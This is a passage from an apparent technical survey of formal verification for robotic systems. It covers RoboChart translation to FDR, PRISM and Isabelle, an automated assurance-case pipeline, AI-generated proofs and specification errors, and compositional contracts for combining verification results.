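| Isabelle definitions to executable code | A general mathematical argument about Isabelle's code generator |

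The strongest results therefore connect one mathematical theory to another, while the step from an engineer's diagram to mathematics has much weaker support. For example, RoboChart's official semantics represents each state and variable of a state machine as a separate CSP process, and these processes run in parallel and exchange messages. In their 2018 work, Foster and colleagues instead modelled the state machine as a single loop, which makes proofs easier. They suggested that a refinement strategy could relate the two versions, but did not carry it out. Their proof shows that the loop cannot deadlock. Whether this also holds for the official version depends on an equivalence that nobody had proved.

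The five scenarios from Ye and colleagues also provide limited evidence. FDR confirmed that the official semantics allows each animated run, two for the chemical detector and three for a robot in a corridor. This check would detect forbidden behaviour in those runs but not permitted behaviour missing from the animation, and it does not cover other models.

It is feasible to prove a whole translator correct, as Xavier Leroy and colleagues did in the 2000s for CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language. RoboChart adds timing and parallel components, which make such a proof harder, but AI agents can now do much of the work, as Kan and colleagues' proofs for Iris suggest. It takes less work to check each translated model against its source instead of proving the translator correct. An engineer would have to repeat the check whenever the diagram changed, though a computer could do most of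 the check.

A proof that RoboTool's generator is correct would have to compare its output with the official CSP rules, which define the meaning of a RoboChart diagram. The proof could show that the generator follows those rules, but not that the rules match what a roboticist thinks the diagram means. Designers can more easily notice misreadings, such as forgetting that RoboChart operations take no time, when they can step through the model and watch what it does. Ye and colleagues found several problems in one RoboChart model using their animations and Isabelle definitions.

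## Checking one model with several tools

Software from the University of York can translate a RoboChart diagram for the refinement checker FDR, the probabilistic model checker PRISM and the theorem prover Isabelle. An engineer might use FDR to search for a run in which the patrol robot ignores a hazard, PRISM to compute how likely its battery is to run flat, and Isabelle to prove results for every possible speed. Combining the answers is difficult because they come from different models of time, chance and the robot's surroundings.

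### Why the tools are hard to combine

FDR and PRISM need a finite model. In practice, as Foster and colleagues explain, the modeller has to replace each data type with a small number of values. For the patrol robot's speed, these might be 0, 0.5 and 1 m/s. The search could miss a fault that appears only at 0.7 m/s, unless somebody shows that the three values represent all the others. Constants need values too, so a PRISM result for a 20-unit battery does not cover a 19-unit one. Isabelle can treat the speed and the battery size as symbols and prove a result for all values.

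However, Isabelle may need more help, because a proof can depend on an invariant that somebody has to think of, such as the braking inequality. A failed FDR check produces a counterexample, but a failed proof attempt may mean only that nobody has found the right argument.

Time has a different meaning in each model. Suppose the patrol robot receives `hazard`, stores its position, changes mode and sends `stop`. In tock-CSP, all four steps can happen between one `tock` and the next, so they take no time. PRISM works on Markov models, which describe random steps between states. Ye and Woodcock note that every transition in these models takes one unit of time. If each of the four steps becomes a transition, the response takes four units. The robot would meet a three-unit deadline in the tock-CSP model but miss it in the PRISM model, although both models come from the same diagram.

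The tools also treat choices differently. Suppose the robot reaches a fork where a box blocks the left aisle with probability 0.1 and the right aisle with probability 0.3. If the robot chooses by tossing a fair coin, the model is a Markov chain, in which every step has a known probability, and the chance of meeting a box is 0.2. If the designer has left the choice open, the model is a Markov decision process, and PRISM can give only a range, from 0.1 to 0.3. FDR does not use the probabilities, so it would find that the robot can meet a box, however small the chance.

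Finally, a RoboChart model responds to outside events, but PRISM works with closed models, which receive no outside inputs. Ye and Woodcock therefore let engineers add a model of the robot's surroundings in RoboCertProb. If that model produces hazards only while the robot drives straight ahead, PRISM cannot find a fault in how the robot handles hazards during a turn, although FDR could find it in the same RoboChart diagram.

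Every verdict therefore holds only under certain conditions. If an assurance case cites an FDR result for three speeds and a PRISM result for a 20-unit battery, its evidence covers only a robot that meets both conditions.

### From a requirement to evidence

Yan and colleagues built a pipeline that selects a tool for each requirement, runs it and puts the result into an assurance case. The case already contains the claims and placeholders for the evidence.

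An engineer first rewrites each software requirement in Kapture, a requirements tool from D-RisQ. The engineer chooses one of nine templates and fills its gaps with the names of events, states and constants from the RoboChart model. A program then copies these names into an assertion template, a ready-made piece of input for one of the tools. There are eleven assertion templates because two kinds of requirement have two each.

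| What the requirement concerns | Assertion templates | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| One event following another, with no time limit | 2 (everywhere, or only in a given state) | FDR |
| A response within a deadline | 1 | FDR |
| Whether the software can reach a state | 1 | FDR |
| Deadlock, where the software can do nothing more | 2 | FDR or Isabelle |
| Divergence, or endless internal activity | 1 | FDR |
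| Termination | 1 | FDR |
| A limit on a probability | 1 | PRISM |
| A limit on an average total, such as moves or energy | 1 | PRISM |
| Order or eventual occurrence, in temporal logic | 1 | PRISM |

Sentences in Kapture have no formal meaning until the assertion template gives them one. Yan and colleagues therefore can't prove the translation correct, because there is no earlier meaning to check it against. An engineer can only judge whether the template's meaning suits the requirement.

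RoboTool then translates the diagram, runs the tool and writes a report. A second program reads the report and uses labels from Kapture to find the claim that the result should support. If a requirement involves several checks, they must all succeed. The program replaces the claim's placeholder or old evidence with the new result, even if the check failed, so that an outdated success does not remain in the case. After a change to the model, an engineer can rerun the whole process without editing the case by hand. Yan and colleagues still expect an engineer to review the case before it goes to a certification authority.

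Each piece of evidence records the tool, the claim and the outcome. The pipeline does not compare the assumptions behind different results, so a person has to notice if FDR and PRISM have analysed the robot under incompatible ones.

### A flag that never drops

The chemical detector must drop a flag when it detects a dangerous gas. In Kapture, this requirement becomes "when `stop` occurs, `flag` shall also be seen". The Kapture version covers less than the original. If GasAnalysis misread the sensor and never sent `stop` to Movement, the detector would satisfy the Kapture version without dropping a flag.

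With the event names shortened, the pipeline generates this specification:

`Spec = CHAOS(Events) [| {stop} |> (RUN({stop}) /\ (flag -> Spec))`

`CHAOS(Events)` allows any events in any order and may halt at any point. When `stop` occurs, the part after `|>` takes effect. `RUN({stop})` then allows any number of further `stop` events. The operator `/\` lets `flag` interrupt them, after which the specification starts again. FDR checks whether every trace of the robot model is also a trace of `Spec`.

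| What the robot does | Does it drop the flag? | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| `stop`, then `flag` | Yes | Pass |
| `stop`, then halts | No | Pass |
| `stop`, repeated for ever | No | Pass |
| `stop`, then `obstacle`, then `flag` | Yes | Fail |

The robot that halts passes because its longest trace is ⟨stop⟩, which `Spec` allows. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the template's single-state version, which does not force the required event ever to occur.

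The robot that meets an obstacle fails the check even though it drops the flag, because `Spec` allows only `stop` and `flag` after a `stop`. Hiding all other events from the check would remove this false alarm, but then every robot would pass, because `Spec` accepts both `stop` and `flag` at every point.

Yan and colleagues plan to support CSP's failures model, which accounts for refusals and so would catch the robot that halts. The template would also need to change. After a `stop`, the current `Spec` never refuses another `stop`, so a failures check would reject a correct robot that accepts only `flag` at that point.

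A deadline solves the problem without recording refusals. Suppose the engineer requires `flag` within two time units of `stop`. The deadline template refuses a third `tock` until `flag` occurs. In tock-CSP, time continues after a process halts, so the halted robot has the trace ⟨stop, tock, tock, tock⟩ and the check fails. The template also hides all events except `stop`, `flag` and `tock`, so an obstacle event between `stop` and `flag` doesn't make the check fail.

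As with other deadlines in tock-CSP, engineers need a separate check that time can always advance. They also have to choose the number of time units, because the original requirement has no deadline. If no deadline is suitable, they can use the temporal-logic template for PRISM to require that the flag drops eventually.

The template does not help if the engineer chooses the wrong event. The detector must also record an obstacle's location within one time unit. Yan and colleagues express this as a requirement for an `odometer` event within one time unit of an `obstacle` event. But the odometer measures how far the robot has travelled, and the location arrives with the `obstacle` event. A model that read the odometer and discarded the location would satisfy their version of the requirement.

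### Four case studies

Yan and colleagues tested the pipeline on four other robots. The last two columns give average times on a laptop-class computer, not counting the checks.

| Robot | Tool | States / transitions in the diagram | Assertions | Generating assertions | Adding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail delivery | PRISM | 8 / 11 | 3 | 39 ms | 56 ms |
| Painting | FDR | 7 / 10 | 4 | 277 ms | 87 ms |
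| Underwater | Isabelle | 5 / 18 | 1 | 580 ms | 92 ms |
| Maintenance | FDR | 25 / 35 | 4 | 67 ms | 112 ms |

The mail robot serves eight offices and recharges at a ninth location. It starts with 20 units of charge, uses one per move and regains four at each charging step. One requirement is that the probability of running out of power is below 0.5 at each office. PRISM expanded an eight-state diagram into a model with 643,972 states and 1,405,869 transitions. It checked each office separately, taking 40 to 44 seconds for each and about five and a half minutes in total. All eight checks succeeded.

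They are less reassuring than they sound, because a robot that was certain to run flat somewhere, with a probability of 1/8 at each office, would also pass. Another requirement is that the robot makes more than eight moves on average before it runs out of power. At one unit per move, a full battery lasts for at least 20 moves, so this requirement could hardly fail. The last requirement is that the robot does not get stuck in at least one run. Since the robot may stay where it is at each step, a run in which it never moves might be enough. Even if PRISM's calculations are correct, they give little reason to expect the mail to arrive.

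The painting robot charges paint particles with a high voltage, and a spark could start a fire. If the controller's 24-volt supply fails, it has to set two outputs to zero: the requested voltage and the signal that regulates the actual voltage. Yan and colleagues used the flag template for both. Taken literally, the two specifications contradict each other, because after a power failure one allows only the first output to change next and the other allows only the second. An engineer can avoid the conflict by hiding all events except the power status and the output in question. The model's name in a published FDR report, `mod_sys_setpoint`, suggests that they did something like this. The check in that report succeeded, covering 210,022 states and 4,674,325 transitions.

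With the other events hidden, the check on the requested voltage is useful because it fails if the controller requests anything other than zero after the power goes off. But it would still pass if the controller froze and left the old request in force. Yan and colleagues list continued high voltage after a power failure among the hazards, so the deadline template would have been better.

For the underwater robot, they checked a safety monitor called the Last Response Engine, which is meant to prevent collisions with structures on the seabed. Its parameters are real numbers, so FDR could not check the model directly. They translated it into a Z-Machine, a description of a state and the operations that change it, and used Isabelle to prove that it cannot deadlock, meaning that some operation is always available. A purpose-built proof method reduced the problem to a small goal, and Isabelle's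 Sledgehammer tool automatically found a one-line proof of it. The result does not show that the monitor prevents collisions, because the available operation could still be the wrong one.

The maintenance robot unscrews laptop screens and adapts when it meets a new type of screw. FDR checked that one state machine answers requests for camera images, and that another can reach its planning state and is free of deadlock and divergence. The image check again used the flag template, so it would pass even if the first machine halted after a request. A deadlock check on that machine would catch such a halt, but Yan and colleagues checked only the planning machine for deadlock.

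### What the pipeline leaves to people

None of the four robots needed more than one tool. Yan and colleagues assign the chemical detector's deadlock check to both FDR and Isabelle, but the detector is not one of the case studies. They therefore show that one process can operate three tools, but give much less evidence about combining the tools' results on a single robot. The models were also small, with 12 assertions in all.

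The pipeline uses Isabelle only to prove deadlock freedom, although it could also prove properties of real-valued speeds and distances that FDR and PRISM cannot handle directly. Engineers still have to attach Isabelle's results to the assurance case by hand.

When a check fails, RoboTool's report shows which assertion failed but not why, and the assurance case records only the failure. To find a counterexample, the engineer has to open FDR or use separate features of PRISM or Isabelle. The engineer then has to decide whether to correct the model, the requirement or the template.

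Filling in a template takes five to ten minutes. Yan and colleagues estimate that an engineer would otherwise spend three to ten minutes writing each assertion and one or two minutes updating each claim. For 30 requirements, that is 2.5 to 5 hours with the templates and 2 to 6 hours without them, so the pipeline saves little time at first. It saves time later, when the model changes but the requirements do not, because it can redo everything except the checks in seconds.

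To test the generated assertions, Yan and colleagues compared them with assertions that experts had written for the same models in earlier work. The results agreed in every case. This comparison would reveal gross errors, but two different assertions can both pass on a correct model. Comparing them on deliberately faulty models, such as a detector that halts before dropping its flag, would have been more informative.

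Kapture also cannot check whether a set of requirements is consistent. NASA's FRET can, and Yan and colleagues suggest it as another way to enter temporal and probabilistic requirements. FRET does not support CSP, so it could not replace the templates for CSP.

### Proofs written by AI

AI systems can now write proofs on a scale that would have been impractical for people. In September 2026, Anthropic's model Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude took 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

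Similar work on software followed. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. In November, Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026) announced that Google DeepMind's agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions.

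Published results for Isabelle are more modest, but they come from small or older models. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) introduces a prover with seven billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and reports that it proved 51.67% of the theorems it attempted from the seL4 operating-system kernel. The paper also reports that an earlier system proved 27.06% of a sample of 340. General-purpose models can fail because they lack project-specific knowledge. In an example from *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, two models identified a theorem as coming from seL4 but could not correctly use `wp`, a proof command that seL4's developers rely on, even after several rounds of error messages.

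*IsabeLLM* (2026) describes an interface that combines a language model with Sledgehammer. If a proof fails, the program tries Sledgehammer before returning to the model. It also removes facts the model has invented and looks for `sorry`, which marks a proof as unfinished in Isabelle. The underwater robot's deadlock proof did not need such help, but a system like this would be more useful for the properties that Yan and colleagues have not yet checked in Isabelle, such as limits on speed and distance.

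Anthropic's results for the 123 libraries cover only 239 specified entry points, inputs smaller than 64 MB and a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They establish that the programs do not crash, but the programs could still return wrong answers.

For robots, correctness depends on further conditions. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a system called LIMP that translates spoken-style instructions into a temporal logic formula and constructs a plan that satisfies it. The plan is correct relative to the formula, the objects the system has matched with the words, and its model of the robot's actions. If somebody tells the patrol robot to avoid the loading bay but the system matches those words with the car park, the robot can follow a provably correct plan through the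 loading bay.

### From English to formula

Language models can also write the formulas. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave 15 requirements in ordinary English to six models released in 2025. Each model translated each requirement five times, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand. The share of correct first attempts ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. Newer models may do better.

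Long requirements were not always the hardest. All the models correctly translated one with several stopping conditions, because its wording closely matched the structure of the logic. They did worst, with 17% of attempts correct, on a requirement that operators may override a control manually except under two conditions, e and h. A typical answer was

□((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → ○p)

where a means that automatic control is active, p that the override is permitted, and ○ "at the next step". The formula requires permission when neither exception applies. If e is true, the left side is false and the whole implication is true, whether or not the system permits the override. A system that always permitted it would pass. Newcomb and Ochoa found 23 formulas with the fault that they could be true although the system violated the requirement.

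If a model tries five times, it is more likely to produce at least one correct formula, but somebody has to recognise which one is correct. Agreement between attempts is a poor guide to correctness. GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model on the first attempt but the least consistent, partly because it wrote the same meaning in different ways.

Newer models make similar mistakes when they write specifications for programs. In one problem from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), the program had to pair numbers with no common factor greater than 1. The specification from GPT-5.3-Codex required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6, which share the factor 3. A prover could correctly verify a program against this specification even if the program gave wrong answers.

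A successful proof can even hide such an error. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports 14 specification errors in a set of test problems. Nine were found only by human reviewers, and in all nine cases the system had already proved the wrong statement. Failed proof attempts revealed two errors that the reviewers missed, and both methods found the other three. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) found that attempts to prove programs correct sometimes exposed faulty specifications that had passed a formal comparison with a reference version. Attempting a proof can therefore help find bad specifications, but people still need to read them.

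One remedy is to translate the formula back into English. In *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), one model describes a specification without seeing the original requirement, and another compares that description with the requirement. Hiding the requirement matters because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to interpret the specification as sorting. It may fail to report that an empty list would satisfy a specification that requires only increasing order.

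Amster and colleagues tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications in four formal languages. Its score, the average of the proportions of faithful specifications accepted and faulty ones rejected, was between 88% and 93%, compared with 80% to 84% for a single model shown both texts without further guidance. The advantage shrank with stronger judges and disappeared with the strongest. Most of the faults were artificial, such as a changed number or a negated statement, and may be easier to notice than a misunderstood requirement. All 182 faulty examples in the programming language Dafny had passed its verifier.

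*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) proposes a similar check that matches the two English texts clause by clause in both directions. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) instead lets a translator for robot instructions decline to answer, and uses a statistical method to limit how often it accepts a wrong formula. Such limits depend on new instructions resembling the ones the designers used to set them, so a translator calibrated on warehouse patrols might be less reliable in a hospital.

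Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that because proofs now take less work, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the errors in these studies support their claim. A team could check the chemical detector's flag specification by translating it back into English, which gives roughly: "After `stop`, nothing except another `stop` may happen before the flag drops." A roboticist who knows no CSP could see that this does not require the robot to drop the flag. An AI system could also write a faulty detector that halts after `stop` and run the check on it. If the faulty detector passes, the team knows that the specification is too weak before anyone puts the result in an assurance case.

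## Combining results about parts into a result about the whole

Even a proof of the right property usually covers only one part of a robot. Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, worked with a simulation of NASA's Mars rover. Messages between Earth and Mars take 4 to 24 minutes, so they added a software agent that makes the rover's decisions on the spot. The agent sends the rover round three waypoints, A, B and C. It should skip a waypoint while the radiation there is high, and it should not open the rover's arm or mast in strong wind. Cardoso and colleagues applied four techniques to different parts of the system:

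| Technique | What it covered | Example of a property |
|---|---|---|
| AJPF, a model checker for agent programs | The agent's code | After sending the rover to A, the agent eventually believes that it is at A |
| Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier | A separate model of how the agent responds to its surroundings | The agent selects no action until the wheels, arm and mast are ready |
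| CSP and FDR | Messages between the agent's side and the hardware controllers | After sending the arm a task, the software eventually receives a result |
| Runtime monitors | The running simulation | Readings of wind and radiation are positive |

Suppose mission control asks whether the rover always reaches A when the agent sends it there. The AJPF property concerns what the agent believes, and the FDR property concerns the arrival of a message, which can report a failed move. To answer the question, somebody would still have to show that the agent believes it is at A only after a successful move, and that a successful move really ends at A. The Dafny results apply to the agent's code only if the code and the Dafny model make the same decisions.

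One Dafny condition also leaves a gap. It requires the software to report the environment as "Fine" if wind and radiation are both below 5, but taken alone, it would also let the software report "Fine" in a gale. Cardoso and colleagues used the Dafny model to decide what to monitor, which informally connects two of the techniques. They left for future work a framework that links all the results.

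### Contracts

Most of the same researchers later proposed such a link, with some of the Verifiability Node's funding. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, give each component a contract, which is a promise of a guarantee, provided that stated assumptions about its inputs hold. They designed the method for ROS, where programs called nodes exchange messages. For a node with inputs i and outputs o, the contract has the form

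A(i) ⇒ ◇G(o)

If the input satisfies the assumption A, the node eventually produces an output that satisfies the guarantee G. Two nodes in a chain need four conditions:

1. A₁(i₁) ⇒ ◇G₁(o₁)
2. A₂(i₂) ⇒ ◇G₂(o₂)
3. o₁ = i₂
4. G₁(o₁) ⇒ A₂(i₂)

An engineer can then conclude that

A₁(i₁) ⇒ ◇G₂(o₂)

If A₁ holds, node 1 eventually produces an output that satisfies G₁. That output is node 2's input, and by condition 4 it satisfies A₂, so node 2 eventually produces an output that satisfies G₂. Similar rules cover a node that feeds several others, a node that needs inputs from several others, and a loop. The rule for several inputs assumes that early messages remain available until the last one arrives.

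Suppose the patrol robot's sensor guarantees that the error e in its distance readings is below 0.2 metres, and the planner assumes an error below 0.3 metres. Condition 4 becomes

e < 0.2 ⇒ e < 0.3

which is true for every e. The robot has to start braking at least 1.1 metres from a box, so the planner adds its assumed error and brakes when the reading falls below 1.4 metres.

A software update then raises the sensor's error to 0.4 metres. The new guarantee, e < 0.4, does not imply e < 0.3, since the error could be 0.35. The sensor meets its new contract and the planner's proof is still correct, but the conclusion about the robot no longer follows. A reading of 1.4 metres could now mean the box is only 1 metre away. The robot would drive on until its next decision, brake too late and hit the box at about 0.3 m/s. An engineer can repair the chain by raising the braking threshold to 1.5 metres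 and verifying the planner again for e < 0.4. If the planner's guarantee stays the same, nobody has to re-examine the components that depend on it.

Condition 3 fails if the sensor measures from its lens and the planner measures from the bumper. Luckcuck and colleagues' rules match messages to contracts by type and order, so a message with its x and y coordinates swapped would still match.

The symbol ◇ also sets no deadline, as in the patrol robot's first stop rule. Engineers could put a time limit in each contract and add up the limits along the chain, but Luckcuck and colleagues leave precise timing to a later stage of development.

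### A rover in a nuclear store

Luckcuck and colleagues tried their rules on a simulated rover that measures radiation at 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store. They divided its software into four nodes and verified each differently. They reviewed the code that estimates the rover's position, tested navigation in simulated drives, and model checked the decision-making agent with AJPF. They wrote a proof by hand for the node that classifies radiation as green, orange or red.

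The agent's contract assumes only that the radiation status is one of the three colours. The radiation node's contract guarantees this, so the composition step is easy. It shows that the agent's guarantee eventually holds, provided that the rover has a single estimated position and the radiation reading is not negative. In other words, the agent responds correctly to the reports it receives. Showing that the rover inspects all 12 waypoints would also require reasoning about many rounds of commands and reports.

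The rules treat a contract as true once somebody has verified the node, but the links between contracts and verification tools are informal. In 47 simulated drives, the rover stopped on average 21.4 centimetres from its goal. Luckcuck and colleagues accepted this because they had set a tolerance of 25 centimetres. However, the worst drive ended 43 centimetres away, and the contract makes no exception for bad drives. (The standard deviation they report, 4 millimetres, must be a mistake, since the worst drive alone would push it above 3 centimetres.)

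Two guarantees in the agent's contract can conflict, which is a different problem. One requires the agent to inspect any uninspected waypoint it has reached, and the other requires it to head for the exit if the radiation status is orange or red. If the agent learns of dangerous radiation before inspecting a waypoint it has reached, no single command satisfies both. The formula Luckcuck and colleagues gave AJPF for the inspection guarantee applies only when there is no danger. This is probably what they meant, but it is weaker than the guarantee in the contract.

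Contracts are more convincing as a way to swap one component for another. Luckcuck and colleagues wrote a second agent in Dafny for the same contract, and the reasoning about the rest of the rover did not change. A programmer would still have to rewrite the Dafny agent as a ROS node. Luckcuck and colleagues also examined 56 published verification studies and judged their approach applicable to 20. Another 20 concerned swarms and other distributed systems with no fixed number of members, which their rules cannot handle.

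The rules derive whatever the contracts imply, which may not be what the owner wants to know. Luckcuck and colleagues derived that a different rover recharges fully when it needs to, but not that it never runs out of battery. *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, an earlier study of that rover by Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues, started from the battery requirement. The model checker Kind2 took less than 20 seconds to show that the components' contracts imply this requirement.

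### Components that depend on each other

Luckcuck and colleagues assume that contracts do not depend on each other in a circle, although robots contain many feedback loops. Suppose the patrol robot's planner guarantees that it never commands more than 1 m/s if the measured speed never exceeds 1 m/s, and the motors guarantee that they never exceed 1 m/s if the commands never do. A robot that commands and drives at 2 m/s from the start satisfies both contracts, because both assumptions are false.

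Reasoning step by step in time can break the circle. Let cₙ mean that the command is within the limit at step n, and sₙ that the speed is. The engineer shows that

- s₀ holds, because the robot starts at rest;
- sₙ ⇒ cₙ₊₁, because the planner uses the previous speed;
- cₙ₊₁ ⇒ sₙ₊₁, because the motors follow the current command.

By induction, the speed stays within the limit for ever.

This argument does not work for promises that something will eventually happen. Suppose the planner eventually sends a route if the motors report that they are ready, and the motors eventually report that they are ready if they receive a route. Each can wait for ever for the other without breaking its contract. The calculus's guarantees all have this form, so an engineer who applies the calculus to a circular system needs a separate argument that one component acts first.

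Feedback between components also slows automatic tools. Bourbouh and colleagues wanted to show that their rover visits every reachable hot spot on a grid, a property that depends on a loop between its planning and battery components. Kind2 took minutes for a 3 × 3 grid and hours for a 4 × 4 grid, and it had not finished after several days on larger grids.

A shared semantics can make it easier to add a component. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) extends a verified design for cars that drive in a close convoy. The original verification assumed that the cars change lanes safely. The paper adds a controller that reserves road space for each car, including its braking distance, and treats overlapping reservations as a collision.

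The new controller P runs in parallel with an existing component Q, and each can only restrict what the other does. If one ignores P's own events, then

Traces(P ∥ Q) ⊆ Traces(Q)

The combination therefore refines Q and keeps the properties of Q's traces. But two components can restrict each other so much that neither can do anything, so Kamali and colleagues also had to check for deadlock. They kept the earlier results about the agent's decisions and focused the new work on timing. The argument relies on giving both components the same kind of mathematical meaning, here as automata.

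### Parts that only probably work

None of the composition rules that Luckcuck and colleagues give includes probabilities. Suppose the patrol robot's sensor meets its guarantee on a patrol with probability 0.99, and its planner does so with probability 0.98. The chance that at least one fails cannot exceed 0.01 + 0.02, so both succeed with probability at least

1 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.97

This holds however the failures are related. If they are independent, the probability is 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702, almost the same as the general minimum of 0.97. The difference is larger for 50 parts that each succeed with probability 0.99, where the general minimum is 0.5 and independence gives about 0.605.

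Independence matters much more for backups. Suppose the robot has two sensors with failure probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, and needs only one of them. If they fail independently, it loses both with probability 0.0002. If the same dust can blind both, that probability could be as high as 0.01, which is 50 times as high.

Contracts sometimes make the assumption of independence unnecessary. If engineers measured the planner's 0.98 only on patrols where the sensor met its guarantee, that figure is already a conditional probability. Multiplying it by the sensor's 0.99 then gives exactly 0.9702, whether or not the failures are related. If the two figures came from separate tests, engineers must justify multiplying them, as with the four success rates in the table-leg handover. Both figures must also use the same unit, since engineers cannot simply multiply a success rate per hour by one per patrol.

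### Relations between separate models

In 2014 General Motors recalled cars because their ignition switches could turn off during a drive, which disabled the airbags, power steering and power brakes. Dozens of people had died. In *IPL*, Ruchkin, Sunshine and colleagues attribute the fault to a mismatch between the electrical, mechanical and software designs. They propose to find such mismatches by checking "integration properties", which are precise statements about how separate models must agree.

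The idea was tested on a wheeled robot, using two models. The power model is a set of equations, fitted to data from the real robot, that predicts the energy each movement uses. The planning model uses PRISM to find a route and tracks the battery level. To reduce the number of states, the planning model merges turns with forward movement, so the two models can give different energy figures.

A combined model would have to evaluate the power equations at each of hundreds of thousands of states, which Ruchkin and colleagues consider impractical. They instead state a single relation that covers every route made up of a straight stretch, a turn and another straight stretch, provided the battery can hold the energy that the power model predicts the route will need. If the robot starts with that energy plus a fixed margin, it must be able to complete the route in the planning model.

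An engineer first lists the possible movements and their predicted energies in a "view". A solver then finds the combinations of movements for which PRISM's answer could affect the result. PRISM analyses those combinations, and the solver uses the answers to decide whether the relation always holds. Ruchkin and colleagues proved that this procedure gives correct answers, and their prototype took up to several hours on large missions. It exposed real faults in one version of the planning model, where a turn added energy to the battery and the model did not check whether the battery had enough charge for the last step.

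The proof of correctness assumes that the views are up to date and that PRISM and the solver work properly. It does not show that either model matches the robot. Suppose the power model can be wrong by 3 units of energy, the planning model by 2, and the models can disagree by 1. In the simplest case these errors add up, so the robot should keep at least 6 units in reserve, of which the integration property provides only the 1 unit for disagreement between the models.

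This approach casts doubt on the claim that methods need a unifying semantics. Ruchkin and colleagues argue that a single model is difficult to build and sometimes impossible. In *Supporting Heterogeneity in Cyber-Physical Systems Architectures*, Rajhans, Bhave and colleagues similarly argue that an all-inclusive model of a system that helps drivers at stop signs would be too complex to analyse. But the two robot models still share the meaning of numbers, equality and arithmetic. Ruchkin and colleagues have therefore reduced the common semantics to the values that the models exchange. The drawback is that an engineer finds only the disagreements that somebody thought to ask about.

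### A shared record of the evidence

VERITAS, which Baras, Damera and colleagues (2026) present in *IDDMBSE*, uses a shared system model in SysML, a diagram language for systems engineers. Model checkers and theorem provers supply proofs, simulations supply statistics, and monitors track the robot as it runs. All the results refer to requirements in that model, so anyone writing an assurance case can find them in one place.

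In one example, three robots each had to reach a goal and avoid obstacles. The researchers computed paths that satisfied these missions in a simplified model, ran them, and scored each run. A positive score means that the robot satisfied its mission, and a higher score means a wider margin. If a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from obstacles, the score could be its smallest distance from an obstacle during the run, minus 0.5. The robots scored 0.199, −0.04 and 0.999, so the second narrowly failed its mission, even though its planned path had satisfied the mission in the model. VERITAS recorded each robot's score next to that robot.

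Baras and colleagues write that the positive scores "certify" the other two robots, but a score covers only the run that produced it. They require a design to pass all three kinds of check, but give no rule for deriving a property of the whole system from the separate results. VERITAS makes results traceable, but people must still judge whether a proof and a simulation filed under the same requirement concern the same behaviour. People must also trust the translation from diagrams to the model checker and the connection between SysML and the robot's software. Baras and colleagues call that connection brittle and plan to replace it with one built on a newer version of SysML.

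A shared record is enough to track which results depend on which requirements, but it does not answer the argument about semantics, because two tools can interpret the same box in a diagram differently.

### Tools that exchange claims

Rushby (2006), in *Harnessing Disruptive Innovation in Formal Verification*, proposed connecting tools through an Evidential Tool Bus, which works like a shared noticeboard. Tools post judgments of the form

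T ⊢ E : A

meaning that tool T provides evidence E for assertion A. Other tools can use A in their own work and post further judgments, until the chain reaches the claim that somebody wanted to establish. The evidence might be a proof that another program can check, a set of passed tests, agreement between two solvers, or merely a tool's good reputation. Rushby objected to building one technology into another tool because the result usually lags behind the best separate tools and loses some of their abilities. For example, the theorem prover PVS had a built-in model checker that could not return counterexamples, because the prover had no way to interpret them.

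A later implementation uses Datalog, a simple language of if-then rules. For the patrol robot, an engineer might write

`stops_in_time(R) :- needs(R, D), detects(R, X), X >= D.`

The rule states that robot R stops in time if it needs distance D to stop, detects boxes from distance X, and X is at least D. The braking proof gives 1.1 metres for D and the sensor tests give 1.1 metres for X, so the bus derives that the robot stops in time. The rule does not check that both distances are measured from the same point.

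The bus can therefore establish that a conclusion follows from recorded claims and rules, and show where each claim came from. People must trust the rules, the tools, and the small programs that connect the tools to the bus. In the slides *Evidential Tool Bus*, Rushby compares a tool's claim to testimony, such as "proved by PVS" or "John says it's so". The bus does not examine the contents of such a claim.

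This design also requires the tools to agree on what their conclusions mean, though each can keep its own semantics internally. Rushby suggested logic as the shared language for assertions, with higher-order logic as a candidate for its most general form.

Adoption of the Evidential Tool Bus has been slow. *Supporting Risk Management for Medical Devices via the Riskman Ontology and Shapes* (2024) notes that the bus's available implementation had not changed since 2016. A successor, ETB2, lets several organisations exchange claims and run verification automatically, according to fortiss' *Evidential Tool Bus*. Shankar, Kim and colleagues (2024) demonstrated ETB2 on an industrial aviation workflow in *Continuous Safety & Security Evidence Generation, Curation and Assurance Case Construction*. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) applied the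 bus to automated driving and found the rules manageable for simple workflows. That paper did not establish the individual claims, such as the claim that the testing tool had missed no failures.

### How much the parts need to share

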